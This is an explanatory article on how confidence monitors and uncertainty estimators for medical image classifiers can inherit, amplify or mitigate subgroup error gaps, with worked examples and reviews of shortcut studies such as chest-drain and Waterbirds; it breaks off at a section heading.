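# Do Uncertainty Estimators Inherit, Amplify or Mitigate the Subgroup Biases of the Classifiers They Monitor?

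## What is a confidence monitor, and what would make one biased?

A confidence monitor is software that estimates how much a person should trust each prediction another model makes. In medicine, that other model, the primary classifier, typically predicts a diagnosis from an image. The monitor scores each diagnosis, and the hospital or developer sets a threshold. Predictions that score below the threshold go to a clinician or carry a warning, and those above it stand. Researchers call this arrangement selective classification, failure prediction or uncertainty quantification, among other names.

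Hospitals have reason to want monitors. Radiology tools made up about 76% of the AI-enabled medical devices the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by December 2025, according to *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Most healthcare AI systems in use lack robust performance monitoring, so clinicians must judge for themselves which outputs to believe.

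A chest X-ray example from the Stanford AI Lab shows how a monitor works. A patient has a pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest drain, so drains appear in many X-rays with an effusion and few without. The classifier relies on the drain as a cue. This patient has not been treated yet, so the X-ray shows no drain and the classifier outputs "negative" with a confidence of 0.7. If the threshold is 0.8, the system withholds the answer and a doctor reads the X-ray, but if it is 0.6, the system returns the wrong answer.

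The classifier performs poorly on untreated patients, and a monitor might compensate for this. The Stanford AI Lab reasons that a monitor that detects errors should most help the groups with the lowest accuracy, because errors come disproportionately from those groups. This assumes that the monitor detects errors equally well in every group, and a monitor is biased when it doesn't. The effect of that bias on patients is not obvious, because a biased monitor can still narrow the gap between groups, while an unbiased one can leave much of it in place.

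### Where the scores come from

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) describes the system as a classifier *h* paired with a function *g* that assigns a confidence score. For a case *x* and a threshold τ, the system outputs *h(x)* if *g(x, h)* ≥ τ and otherwise abstains. Monitors differ in how they obtain *g*.

The monitors that need the least computation reuse numbers the classifier already produces. Most neural classifiers end in a softmax function, which turns raw outputs into probabilities that sum to one, and the largest probability serves as the confidence. Entropy, −Σ *p* log *p* over the classes, measures how evenly the probability is spread. With two classes, both scores rank patients in the same order of confidence. With three, the rankings can differ. For example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have the same maximum as 0.5,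 0.25 and 0.25, but the second set has higher entropy. Both scores take a single pass through the network. Neither adds any information to the classifier's output, so when the classifier is confidently wrong, the maximum probability is still high and the entropy is still low.

Other monitors collect several predictions for the same image and measure how much they vary. Monte Carlo dropout does this with dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. It leaves dropout on while the network classifies a new image several times. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues (2026) used 50 repetitions per retinal photograph. They also tried test-time augmentation, giving the network 20 slightly altered copies of each image. For a deep ensemble, according to the tutorial *UQMIA* (2026), developers train the same architecture several times from different random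 starting points and use the disagreement among the resulting networks as the uncertainty signal.

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible diagnoses instead of a score. The developer first sets aside some cases with known labels. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, a study of skin lesions, used about 500. For each case, the method computes a misfit score, which measures how badly the model's output fits the true label. A simple choice is one minus the probability the model gave that label. The method then finds the cut-off below which 90% of these scores fall, with a small correction for sample size. For a new patient, the set contains every label whose misfit score is under the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.85, a patient with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for two diagnoses gets a set with one label, and a patient with 0.7 and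 0.3 gets both. A hospital can treat a set with two labels as a flag that the model is uncertain.

If new patients resemble the calibration cases, the method guarantees that about 90% of sets contain the true label, a share called the set coverage. This guarantee is an average over all patients, so it can hold even when the sets are less reliable for particular groups, as *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) points out. For example, if the sets cover 95% of cases in a group that makes up four fifths of patients and 70% in the remaining fifth, the average is 90%. Unequal treatment can also appear in the size of the sets. *Adaptive Conformal Redistribution for Inter-class Transitional Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification* (2026) reports fairly stable coverage across most patient subgroups but varying set sizes, although these are point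 estimates without confidence intervals.

A second-stage monitor is a separate model. One design learns to predict the primary classifier's mistakes. Swarup and Hiremath (2026), in *PRISM*, built such a monitor for a model that predicts the results of cricket matches, but the method does not depend on the subject. They label each past prediction 1 if the primary classifier got it wrong and 0 if it got it right, then train a second classifier to predict that label from the primary classifier's confidence, uncertainty estimates and similarity to past cases. The labels must come from data that the primary classifier did not train on, because a model makes unusually few mistakes on its own training examples and a monitor trained on those would predict too few errors. The other design reads the case again. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial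 Hemorrhage Detection AI*, had five networks re-read each head scan and counted how many agreed with the primary classifier. This design needs only the primary classifier's answer, which is an advantage with commercial products because nearly all the alternatives need access to training data, weights or intermediate outputs.

More elaborate monitors have not consistently found more errors than plain softmax confidence. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and Klein, 2022) found softmax confidence to be the best method overall across a large set of image tasks, and *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found that no advanced score consistently beat it on medical images. The 2026 results of Jebeli and colleagues, on more than 242,000 retinal photographs, look similar. They plotted the error rate among accepted predictions against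 the share accepted, and scored each monitor by the area under that curve. Ensemble disagreement, measured as a standard deviation, did worse than softmax confidence in all nine combinations of disease and model. Test-time augmentation helped in some settings and hurt in others. For glaucoma with a general-purpose network, it cut the error rate among accepted predictions from 14.5% to 10.8% when 90% were accepted, but for diabetic retinopathy it made the ranking of errors worse.

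However, their ensemble retrained only the final layer of the network, so its members' predictions could not differ much. In *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods*, Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro (2026) trained complete networks on images of skin lesions, and their ensemble ranked errors best when the task was to classify lesions as malignant or not. They also compared five methods on the same images and found rank correlations of 0.54 to 0.91 between the methods' entropy scores, so the methods mostly gave high uncertainty to the same images. If this holds more widely, replacing one such score with another may not much change which patients a monitor fails. But Koole and colleagues did not test this by group, and all their methods used the same type of network.

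### Two sources of uncertainty

Much of the literature divides uncertainty into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the case itself; *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* lists biological variability and measurement noise as examples in medicine. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, for instance from too few training examples. *JUCAL* (2026) illustrates the difference with a limiting case in which someone knows the exact probability of each diagnosis given the scan. That person has no epistemic uncertainty, even if the scan leaves two diagnoses equally likely.

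With an ensemble the division becomes a formula. Let *p₁* to *p_N* be the members' predictions, *p̄* their average and *H* the entropy. Then

*H(p̄)* = (1/N) Σ *H(pₙ)* + [*H(p̄)* − (1/N) Σ *H(pₙ)*].

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty of the individual members, and the bracket measures their disagreement. Researchers interpret the first as aleatoric uncertainty and the second as epistemic. Suppose every member gives a lesion a 50% chance of being malignant. The total is then at its maximum, and all of it is aleatoric. If instead half the members are certain the lesion is malignant and half are certain it is benign, the average prediction is still 50% and the total is the same, but all of it is epistemic.

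The distinction could, in principle, help explain why a classifier does badly on a patient group. If the training data contained few such patients, epistemic uncertainty should be high and more data should help. If the disease looks more ambiguous in that group, more images of the same kind will not help, though an additional test might.

There are good reasons not to rely on this too heavily. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proved that epistemic uncertainty, as the field usually measures it, need not shrink with more training data. The proof uses two regions. All training data come from the first, where the labels are coin flips, while a single hidden bit fixes every label in the second. Adding cases from the first region leaves the uncertainty about the second unchanged, however many are added, but one case from the second removes it. Young also showed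 that ensemble disagreement can fall to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty stays positive. These are mathematical results, not clinical ones, but a patient group missing from the training data could be in much the same position as the second region. More scans of the patients a hospital already has might then do nothing to reduce the uncertainty about that group, and an ensemble's members might agree even though that uncertainty remains.

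In practice, the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the method used to estimate it. On the same skin images, with the same underlying network, Koole and colleagues found that the epistemic share of the uncertainty was 38.7% under Monte Carlo dropout, 16.1% under a deep ensemble and 2.6% under DropConnect, a relative of dropout that masks individual connections. Definitions conflict too. *Position* (2025) considers a learner that has narrowed the options to two opposite models. Its epistemic uncertainty is maximal if the term means disagreement between the remaining models, but close to zero if it depends on how many remain. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use the two terms for more than two concepts. A finding that a monitor reports "more epistemic uncertainty" for one group therefore means little unless the method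 is stated.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Rabanser and Papernot write this condition as Pr(*Y* = *ŷ* | *s* = *t*) = *t* for every confidence level *t*, where *Y* is the true label, *ŷ* the predicted label and *s* the confidence. The usual summary is expected calibration error, which is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by bin size.

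*Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* stresses that calibration is a property of a population, not of a single prediction. A model can be well calibrated overall and poorly calibrated within subgroups, and *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology* recommends reporting calibration for each clinically relevant subgroup. For example, if a classifier gives every prediction a confidence of 0.8 and is right 90% of the time in one group and 70% in another of equal size, it is perfectly calibrated on the two groups combined. A monitor with a threshold of 0.75 accepts every prediction, and the second group gets three times as many errors as the first.

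A monitor has to rank wrong predictions below right ones, and good calibration alone does not ensure that it does. Rabanser and Papernot show that if a correction improves calibration without changing the order of the confidence scores, the monitor still accepts the same predictions, errors included, at any given acceptance rate. Temperature scaling, the most common correction, can reorder some cases when there are more than two classes, but the effect is small. Conversely, in the skin-lesion comparison, Koole and colleagues found that DropConnect had a higher calibration error than the plain classifier (0.057 against 0.035) but ranked errors slightly better.

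Calibration and error prediction are nevertheless closely connected when subgroups are considered. Rabanser and Papernot draw on a result about multicalibration, which requires confidence to match accuracy in many subgroups at once. A strong form of multicalibration is equivalent to being able to predict one's own errors accurately. If a second model can predict the classifier's errors better than the classifier's confidence can, then the confidence must be wrong for some identifiable set of patients, which may or may not be a demographic group.

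### A classifier whose target is error

*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) defines the monitor's task as outputting "correct" if the score reaches the threshold and "misclassified" if it does not. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) observes that this is an ordinary yes-or-no classification problem. Each primary classifier creates its own version of the problem because each gets different cases wrong, so a monitor's good performance with one classifier is little evidence of how it will perform with another. Since a monitor is itself a classifier, it can be unfair for all the same reasons. For example, it can have too few examples of errors from a small group, or rely on a cue that works for most patients but fails for some.

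Like any classifier, a monitor makes two kinds of mistake. Its missed-error rate is the share of the primary classifier's wrong predictions that it accepts. Its false-alarm rate is the share of correct predictions that it flags. The acceptance rate is the share of all predictions that it accepts, and the deferral rate is the remainder. Papers on selective classification call the acceptance rate "coverage", which is easy to confuse with set coverage in conformal prediction.

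Published results often need converting into these terms. Koole and colleagues report that, with the deep ensemble, deferring the most uncertain 20% of cases lowers the error rate from 7.4% to 2.5%. Per 1,000 images, that is 74 errors before deferral and 20 among the 800 accepted predictions. The monitor catches the other 54 errors, so its missed-error rate is about 27% (20 of 74). Its other 146 flags fall on the 926 correct predictions, so its false-alarm rate is about 16%.

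A monitor can be right about most of the images it flags and still miss most of the classifier's errors. In one test of *SpatialUQ* (2026), a method for chest X-rays, the monitor flags 4.3% of images (1,091), and 640 of those are real errors. Those 640 are only 10% of the classifier's errors, so the missed-error rate is 90%. A stricter threshold would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

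A monitor cannot catch some errors at any threshold that leaves the system useful. Koole and colleagues sorted images by how many of the methods misclassified them. Uncertainty rose with difficulty, as it should, but fell on the images that nearly every method got wrong, where overconfidence was highest. These images were misleading rather than ambiguous, and a monitor that defers only uncertain cases will pass them. If misleading images are more common in one patient group, the monitor will miss more errors in that group even though it applies the same rule to everyone.

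The acceptance rate alone cannot show whether a monitor is biased, because one also has to know which predictions were wrong in each group. In the same study, images of darker skin types had lower entropy, so an entropy monitor would tend to accept more of them. Koole and colleagues attribute the low entropy to the lack of cancers in the test set, which had effectively no malignant lesions for the darkest skin type and only three to six for each of the next two darkest. A higher acceptance rate would therefore not be evidence that the classifier handles darker skin well.

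### Inherit, amplify, mitigate

The error gap is the difference in error rate between two patient groups. Measuring it on all predictions gives the gap for the primary classifier alone, and measuring it on accepted predictions gives the gap that remains once the monitor is in place. Comparing the two shows whether the monitor inherits, amplifies or mitigates the classifier's bias.

A monitor *inherits* the classifier's bias if it works worse for the groups that the classifier serves worse. It may miss a larger share of their errors or raise more false alarms for them. It *amplifies* the bias if the error gap between groups is wider among accepted predictions than among all predictions. It *mitigates* the bias if the gap is narrower among accepted predictions and no group's error rate has risen. Inheritance concerns the monitor's own mistakes, while amplification and mitigation concern the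 classifier's errors among accepted predictions, so a monitor that inherits a bias can also amplify or mitigate it.

The comparison of gaps follows *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis* (Mehta, Shui and Arbel, 2023), which computes the gap in performance between two groups, removes the predictions above a chosen level of uncertainty, and computes the gap again on the rest. The gap should shrink as the filter removes more predictions, and overall performance should not fall. The definition of mitigation above applies the second condition to each group separately, because average performance can hold steady while one group gets worse. In one of the paper's experiments on brain tumours, with training data balanced between large and small tumours, filtering did not widen the gap for two of the three tumour regions, but it does not count as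 mitigation because performance fell in both groups.

A made-up example shows how the verdicts can differ. Groups A and B have 1,000 patients each. The classifier gets 100 predictions wrong in A and 200 in B, so the error rates are 10% and 20%. Four monitors each flag 10% of correct predictions in both groups and differ only in the share of errors they catch. Differences and ratios in the table come from unrounded rates.

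| | Errors caught (A, B) | Error rate among accepted (A, B) | Difference, B minus A | Ratio, B to A | Deferred (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 10.0%, 20.0% | 10.0 points | 2.0 | 0%, 0% |
| Monitor 1 | 60%, 60% | 4.7%, 10.0% | 5.3 points | 2.1 | 15%, 20% |
| Monitor 2 | 80%, 30% | 2.4%, 16.3% | 13.9 points | 6.8 | 17%, 14% |
| Monitor 3 | 50%, 80% | 5.8%, 5.3% | −0.6 points | 0.9 | 14%, 24% |
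| Monitor 4 | 60%, 50% | 4.7%, 12.2% | 7.5 points | 2.6 | 15%, 18% |

In group A, Monitor 1 flags 60 of the 100 errors and accepts the other 40. It also flags 90 of the 900 correct predictions and accepts the other 810. That leaves 40 errors among 850 accepted predictions, or 4.7%.

Monitor 1 treats the groups identically, and the difference between them falls from 10 points to 5.3. By the definition this is mitigation. Yet a patient in B is still about twice as likely as a patient in A to receive a wrong prediction that nobody has flagged. A little algebra explains why. If *m* is the missed-error rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

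odds of error among accepted predictions = odds of error among all predictions × *m* / (1 − *f*).

A monitor with the same *m* and *f* in both groups multiplies both groups' odds of error by the same factor. The odds in B start at 2.25 times those in A (200 to 800, against 100 to 900), and that ratio stays the same however good the monitor is. The percentage-point difference shrinks only because both error rates fall. A smaller difference is therefore weak evidence that a monitor specifically helps the worse-served group.

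Monitor 2 catches most errors in A but few in B, so it inherits and amplifies the classifier's bias. The error rate among accepted predictions still falls in both groups, from 20% to 16.3% in B, so Monitor 2 would pass an evaluation based only on whether it helped each group. It also defers fewer patients in B than in A, although B has twice as many errors.

A monitor has to be considerably better in B than in A to remove the gap. If it catches half of A's errors and has equal false-alarm rates in both groups, then by the formula it must catch 78% of B's errors to break even. Monitor 3 catches 80%, which closes the gap and very slightly reverses it. This is mitigation on either measure. The drawback, which the error rates do not reflect, is that the monitor defers 24% of patients in B and 14% in A.

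Monitor 4 is harder to classify, and perhaps realistic. It catches 60% of errors in A and 50% in B, so it inherits the bias. It also meets the definition of mitigation, because neither group's error rate rises and the difference between them narrows from 10 points to 7.5, or from 100 to 75 extra errors in B per 1,000 accepted predictions. But the ratio of B's error rate to A's rises from 2.0 to 2.6. Both figures are correct, so a study that publishes only one can make the same monitor look helpful or harmful. The safest practice is to publish each group's error rates before and after monitoring, so that readers can calculate both.

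## Why can filtering by confidence widen the gap between groups?

The example above is made up, but ordinary monitors can behave much like Monitor 2, which catches most of group A's errors and few of group B's. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), the founding paper on this problem, showed that raising the confidence threshold improved average accuracy but often did little for the groups with the lowest accuracy, and sometimes lowered their accuracy further. A classifier that does badly on a group tends to be confidently wrong there, so a confidence threshold removes too few of the group's errors and too many of its correct predictions.

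### Five datasets with a shortcut

Jones and colleagues chose datasets in which classifiers often learn a shortcut, a cue that usually appears with the right answer but has no necessary connection to it. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, most training images of waterbirds have water in the background, so a classifier can score well by using the background instead of the bird.

CheXpert-device, the only medical dataset of the five, contains 156,848 chest X-rays from the public CheXpert collection. The researchers sampled them so that pleural effusions and support devices, such as chest drains, appeared together even more often than in the full collection. They then divided the X-rays into four groups by whether the patient had an effusion and whether a device was present. The shortcut of predicting an effusion whenever a device is present is right for patients with both or neither, and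 wrong for patients with only one.

The classifiers were trained in the standard way, by minimising the average loss over all examples, which gives small groups little weight. The researchers used softmax confidence and Monte Carlo dropout as monitors. They raised the confidence threshold step by step and recorded each group's accuracy among accepted predictions.

| Dataset | Task | Shortcut | Accuracy in the worst group as the monitor accepted fewer predictions |
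|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour in portraits | Gender | Fell |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | Mixed: small gains, some losses |
| CheXpert-device | Pleural effusion | Support device | Mixed: small gains, some losses |
| CivilComments | Toxic online comments | Mention of an identity group | Mixed: small gains, some losses |
| MultiNLI | Logical relation between two sentences | Negation words | Rose slowly |

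On CelebA, the classifier's more confident predictions in the worst group were more likely to be wrong, so a stricter threshold lowered that group's accuracy among accepted predictions. On the three datasets with mixed results, the worst group gained at most 10 points before the monitor was accepting so few predictions that the estimates became noisy.

The MultiNLI result is the easiest to mistake for a success because accuracy rose in both of the worst-performing groups. Filtering raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. The worst group's error rate was about one and a half times the next-worst group's before filtering and five times afterwards, so filtering amplified the disparity.

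Dropout was no remedy. The Stanford AI Lab reports that both scores were disproportionately overconfident on wrong predictions from the worst groups.

### The patients whom the drain shortcut fails

Filtering did not appreciably improve accuracy for patients who had an effusion but no drain. A correct answer matters most for these patients, because nobody has treated them yet. When a patient has a drain for an effusion, a doctor has already diagnosed it, so the classifier adds little by detecting it again. CheXpert has one label for all support devices and none specifically for drains, so a device is only a rough sign of treatment.

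*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) had already described the shortcut for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors also commonly treat with a drain. A radiologist reviewing a chest X-ray classifier's mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. The team then labelled the test images for drains and measured the AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. The AUC was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall AUC was still 0.87 because 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that an untreated pneumothorax can kill, whereas a treated one is usually benign.

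Other researchers have since found the same pattern, although its size varies a lot. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* (2022) reports that CheXNet, a well-known chest X-ray classifier, performed poorly on pneumothoraces without a chest drain and better on those with one. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, and five detected pneumothorax better when a drain was present. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, detected the disease no better than chance in another of their tests, so its performance had little room to drop when there was no drain.

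*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026), the most recent study, found a much smaller gap. Simple classifiers trained on the internal features of one such model had an AUC of 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for those without. The drain labels were partly unreliable, which could have made the gap look smaller than it was. For patients without a pneumothorax, the labels came from another model, and of five images the researchers examined closely, three were labelled as having no drain but contained one. The study also compared calibration, which matters more directly for a monitor. The classifier was overconfident for both groups, but marginally less so for patients with drains, so a given confidence would be slightly less reliable for patients without them.

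### Accuracy as a function of the threshold

Jones and colleagues study the margin to explain why filtering fails some groups. The margin is the classifier's confidence, counted as positive when the prediction is correct and negative when it is wrong. They scale confidence to start at zero, where the classifier is undecided, so a large negative margin is a confident mistake.

With a threshold of *t*, the monitor accepts correct predictions with margins above *t* and wrong predictions with margins below −*t*. It flags everything in between. Let *F(x)* be the share of a group's predictions with a margin of at most *x*. The share that is correct and accepted is then 1 − *F(t)*, and the share that is wrong and accepted is *F(−t)*. Accuracy among the group's accepted predictions is

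*A(t)* = (1 − *F(t)*) / (*F(−t)* + 1 − *F(t)*).

If the hospital raises the threshold *t* slightly, the monitor rejects correct predictions with margins just above *t* and wrong ones with margins just below −*t*. Accuracy among the accepted predictions rises if this removes a larger proportion of the errors than of the correct predictions.

Proposition 1 of the paper gives conditions under which we can predict whether a stricter threshold will raise or lower a group's accuracy. The margins must be symmetric around their mean and "left-log-concave", which means that as one moves left from the mean in equal steps, each step cuts the remaining tail by at least as large a proportion as the step before. Normal distributions meet both conditions. If the conditions hold, a stricter threshold raises accuracy in any group where the classifier starts out more than 50% accurate and lowers it in any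 group where the classifier starts out below 50%.

The proof uses symmetry to compare two points on the same tail. If the mean is *M*, the share of predictions above *t* equals the share below 2*M* − *t*. So the question becomes whether a small step to the left removes a larger proportion of the tail at −*t* or at 2*M* − *t*. Left-log-concavity makes that proportion larger further left, and −*t* is the point further left whenever *M* is positive. With symmetric margins, a positive mean is the same thing as accuracy above 50%. (One of the points can lie to the right of the mean, in which case the proof needs an extra step, but the conclusion is the same.)

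A useful classifier can easily be wrong more than half the time in a group where everyone has the same true diagnosis. For example, patients with an effusion and no device are all positive, so a classifier that relies mainly on the device will be wrong about most of them.

### A worked example with normal margins

Suppose the margins in three groups are normally distributed with different means but the same standard deviation of 1. The threshold is 1 for all three groups.

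| Mean margin | Accuracy on all predictions | Accuracy on accepted predictions | Acceptance rate | Missed-error rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 95.6% | 52% | 14% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 59.9% | 68.2% | 33% | 26% | 62% |
| −0.25 | 40.1% | 31.8% | 33% | 38% | 74% |

In the group with a mean of 1, half of the predictions have margins above the threshold, so 50% are accepted and correct. Another 2.3% have margins below −1, two standard deviations below the mean, so they are accepted but wrong. Accuracy on accepted predictions is therefore 50/52.3, or 95.6%.

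Filtering also helps the group with a mean of 0.25, but by less. The gap between it and the group with a mean of 1 widens from about 24 points to about 27, so the monitor amplifies the classifier's bias. The monitor also inherits the bias, since it misses a larger share of errors and flags a larger share of correct predictions in the worse-served group. These effects come entirely from how each group's margins are distributed, because the monitor has no information about group membership and applies one threshold to all patients.

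The group with a mean of −0.25 is the CelebA case. Its most confident predictions are mostly wrong, and its accuracy falls by about 8 points.

Whether the gap widens depends partly on the threshold. At a threshold of 2, accuracy is 99.2% for the group with a mean of 1 and 76.6% for the group with a mean of 0.25. The gap is 22.5 points, slightly narrower than before filtering, because the better-served group has almost no errors left to remove. A study that tests only one threshold could therefore report either amplification or mitigation from the same scores, depending on the threshold it uses. Few hospitals would want a threshold of 2, however, because the monitor would accept only 16% of predictions in the better-served group and 5% in the other.

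Margins that break the conditions of Proposition 1 can behave less predictably. For example, suppose margins follow a Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, centred on 1, which is symmetric but has heavier tails than the normal. Accuracy rises from 80% to 88% as the threshold goes from 0 to 1, then falls to 83% at a threshold of 3. Beyond some point, raising the threshold discards low-confidence predictions that are mostly right, while many confident errors in the tail remain.

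A reversal can also affect a whole dataset. *SECURE-AI* (Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that detects coughs in sound recordings. Its accuracy was 78.2% on all predictions but only 60.4% on the half with the lowest uncertainty under Monte Carlo dropout. Filtering should improve a classifier that starts at 78% if its margins are symmetric and left-log-concave, so these evidently were not. Wrong predictions had lower entropy on average than correct ones (0.451 against 0.571), because the model was often consistently and confidently wrong about speech and unfamiliar noises. After the team recalibrated the model and moved its decision threshold, keeping the most confident half instead raised accuracy by more than 11 points. The reversal was therefore a fault of one score on one set-up, and it could not have been seen without plotting accuracy against the acceptance rate.

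### How much better could a monitor do?

A gap can remain among accepted predictions even when a monitor treats the groups identically, as with Monitor 1. Jones and colleagues therefore compare each monitor with a hypothetical one, the *group-agnostic reference*. At every threshold, the reference accepts as many correct and as many wrong predictions as the real monitor, but picks them at random, regardless of group. Its average accuracy and acceptance rate therefore match the real monitor's. As with Monitor 1, neither its missed-error rate nor its false-alarm rate differs between groups.

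The real monitor in the normal example looks considerably worse when compared with the reference. Suppose the groups with means of 1 and 0.25 are the same size. At a threshold of 1, the real monitor and the reference both raise average accuracy from 72% to 85%, but accuracy in the worse-served group is 68.2% with the real monitor and would be 76.7% with the reference. The real monitor widens the gap between the groups from about 24 points to 27, while the reference would narrow it to about 15. So the gap would shrink if the monitor were as good at finding errors in the worse-served group as it is on average.

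Proposition 3 shows that, for groups in which the classifier is right more than half the time, matching the reference at every threshold requires the worst group to have enough predictions with margins near zero. If its error rate is three times that of the other patients, the share of its predictions with margins near zero must also be at least three times as large. A low threshold removes only low-confidence predictions, so removing the same proportion of a larger number of errors requires proportionately more low-confidence errors.

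In the normal example, the worse-served group has 2.5 times the error rate of the other but only 1.6 times as many predictions near zero, too few to match its higher error rate. Proposition 4 generalises this to any two groups whose margins have the same log-concave shape (the normal is one example), with one group's margins shifted towards the negative side. The worse-served group then cannot beat the reference group at any threshold, because the shift that turns more predictions into errors also moves many of those errors too far below zero for a low threshold to catch.

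To do better than the reference, the worst group would need a differently shaped margin distribution, with most of its extra errors made at low confidence. Standard training does nothing to ensure this. In the experiments, softmax monitors did substantially worse than the reference on the worst groups, so the researchers suggest starting from a classifier that is about equally accurate in every group, such as one trained with group DRO.

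The theorems depend on assumptions about the shape of the margin distribution that real margins may not satisfy. Still, they show that even under fairly ordinary assumptions, a monitor won't necessarily help most in the groups where errors are most common.

### Which part of the score carries the shortcut?

The theory takes the confidence score as given and does not explain how a shortcut comes to affect it. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, November 2026) addresses this by breaking the score into its parts. The study uses vision-language models without further training. Such a model classifies an image by comparing it with a description of each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird". It gives each class a logit, a number that measures how well the image matches the description.

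Let *L₁* be the highest logit and *L₂* the next highest. Sahoo and colleagues split the pair into an average and a difference:

*a* = (*L₁* + *L₂*) / 2 and *d* = *L₁* − *L₂*.

The average, *a*, is high when the image matches the two leading descriptions well overall, and the difference, *d*, is high when it matches one much better than the other. They call *d* the margin, as many researchers do, but unlike the margin in the theory above, its sign doesn't show whether the prediction is right. A monitor can use the difference alone or the maximum logit, which equals *a* + *d*/2. The choice can change which images the monitor accepts. For example, an image with logits of 30 and 28 has a higher maximum but a smaller difference than one with logits of 25 and 22. When there are only two classes, the difference ranks images exactly as softmax confidence does, so the results apply to the most common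 monitor.

On Waterbirds, the difference carries most of the information about the background. When a waterbird is on water, the bird and the background both favour the same class. When it is on land, the background favours the other class and shrinks the difference, even if the model still classifies the bird correctly. In a random pair of images, one with a matching background and one with a mismatched background, the matching image has the larger difference 69% to 75% of the time, depending on the model. It has the larger maximum logit 58% to 61% of the time. Among correct predictions alone, the figure for the difference is still 67% to 72%, so a monitor that uses the difference will raise more false alarms for birds on mismatched backgrounds.

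The researchers then tested whether the background itself changes the score. They made 23,176 composite images, changing the background but keeping each bird's position and size. As a control, they swapped one water scene for another, or one land scene for another. Swapping between land and water changed the difference 1.67, 1.56 and 1.39 times as much as the control did in the three models, but changed the average only 1.04 to 1.09 times as much. This is good evidence that the background affects the score mainly through the difference. However, the ratio of 1.39 fell short of the 1.5 the researchers had set as their criterion, and models may respond differently to pasted images than to real photographs.

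If the difference reflects the shortcut, the maximum logit should give the groups more similar acceptance rates. The next table compares the two at a target acceptance rate of 80%. The acceptance gap is the overall acceptance rate minus that of the least accepted group. NICO++ contains photographs in 60 categories, grouped by six contexts such as grass, rock and dim light.

| Dataset and model | Acceptance gap, difference → maximum logit | Error rate among accepted, worst group | Error rate among accepted, overall |
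|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, OpenAI CLIP | 13.3 → 4.2 points | 28.1% → 26.1% | 9.8% → 12.2% |
| Waterbirds, LAION CLIP | 22.0 → 4.0 points | 25.7% → 25.4% | 7.3% → 9.2% |
| Waterbirds, SigLIP | 15.6 → 6.2 points | 5.3% → 7.1% | 1.5% → 3.0% |
| NICO++, OpenAI CLIP | 6.1 → 6.4 points | 11.3% → 16.7% | 6.6% → 10.9% |
| NICO++, LAION CLIP | 7.3 → 4.7 points | 8.8% → 15.4% | 5.2% → 9.3% |
| NICO++, SigLIP | 9.6 → 5.3 points | 2.6% → 9.1% | 1.9% → 5.8% |

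On Waterbirds, the maximum logit makes acceptance far more even but somewhat raises the overall error rate. The worst group's error rate changes by no more than chance could explain in any of the three models. On NICO++, switching to the maximum logit raises the error rate in the worst context by 5.4 to 6.6 points, and for OpenAI CLIP it does no better than adding random noise to the difference. A developer who saw only the Waterbirds acceptance gaps might adopt the maximum logit as a fairness measure and then deploy it somewhere it makes every group worse off.

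These experiments also support the earlier theory. With OpenAI CLIP on Waterbirds, the difference score leaves an error rate of 28.1% in the worst group, while the group-agnostic reference would leave 22.7%. The researchers repeated the tests with plainer prompts, which made the models less accurate and brought each model's accuracy in its worst group below 50%. A stricter threshold on the difference then raised the worst group's error rate in all three models, as Proposition 1 predicts for a group that starts below 50% accuracy. For LAION CLIP, it rose from 73.0% to 78.6% as the target acceptance rate fell from 90% to 70%. With the maximum logit, it fell slightly, from 68.9% to 67.2%. The maximum logit can be high even when two classes have nearly equal scores, so it does not measure uncertainty in the way the theory assumes.

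A more accurate model does not necessarily have a fairer monitor. A larger version of OpenAI CLIP raised accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.5% to 95.0%, but the acceptance gap under the difference score also grew, from 13.3 to 31.8 points. For LAION CLIP, the larger version reduced the gap from 22.0 to 9.1 points.

### From shortcut groups to demographic groups

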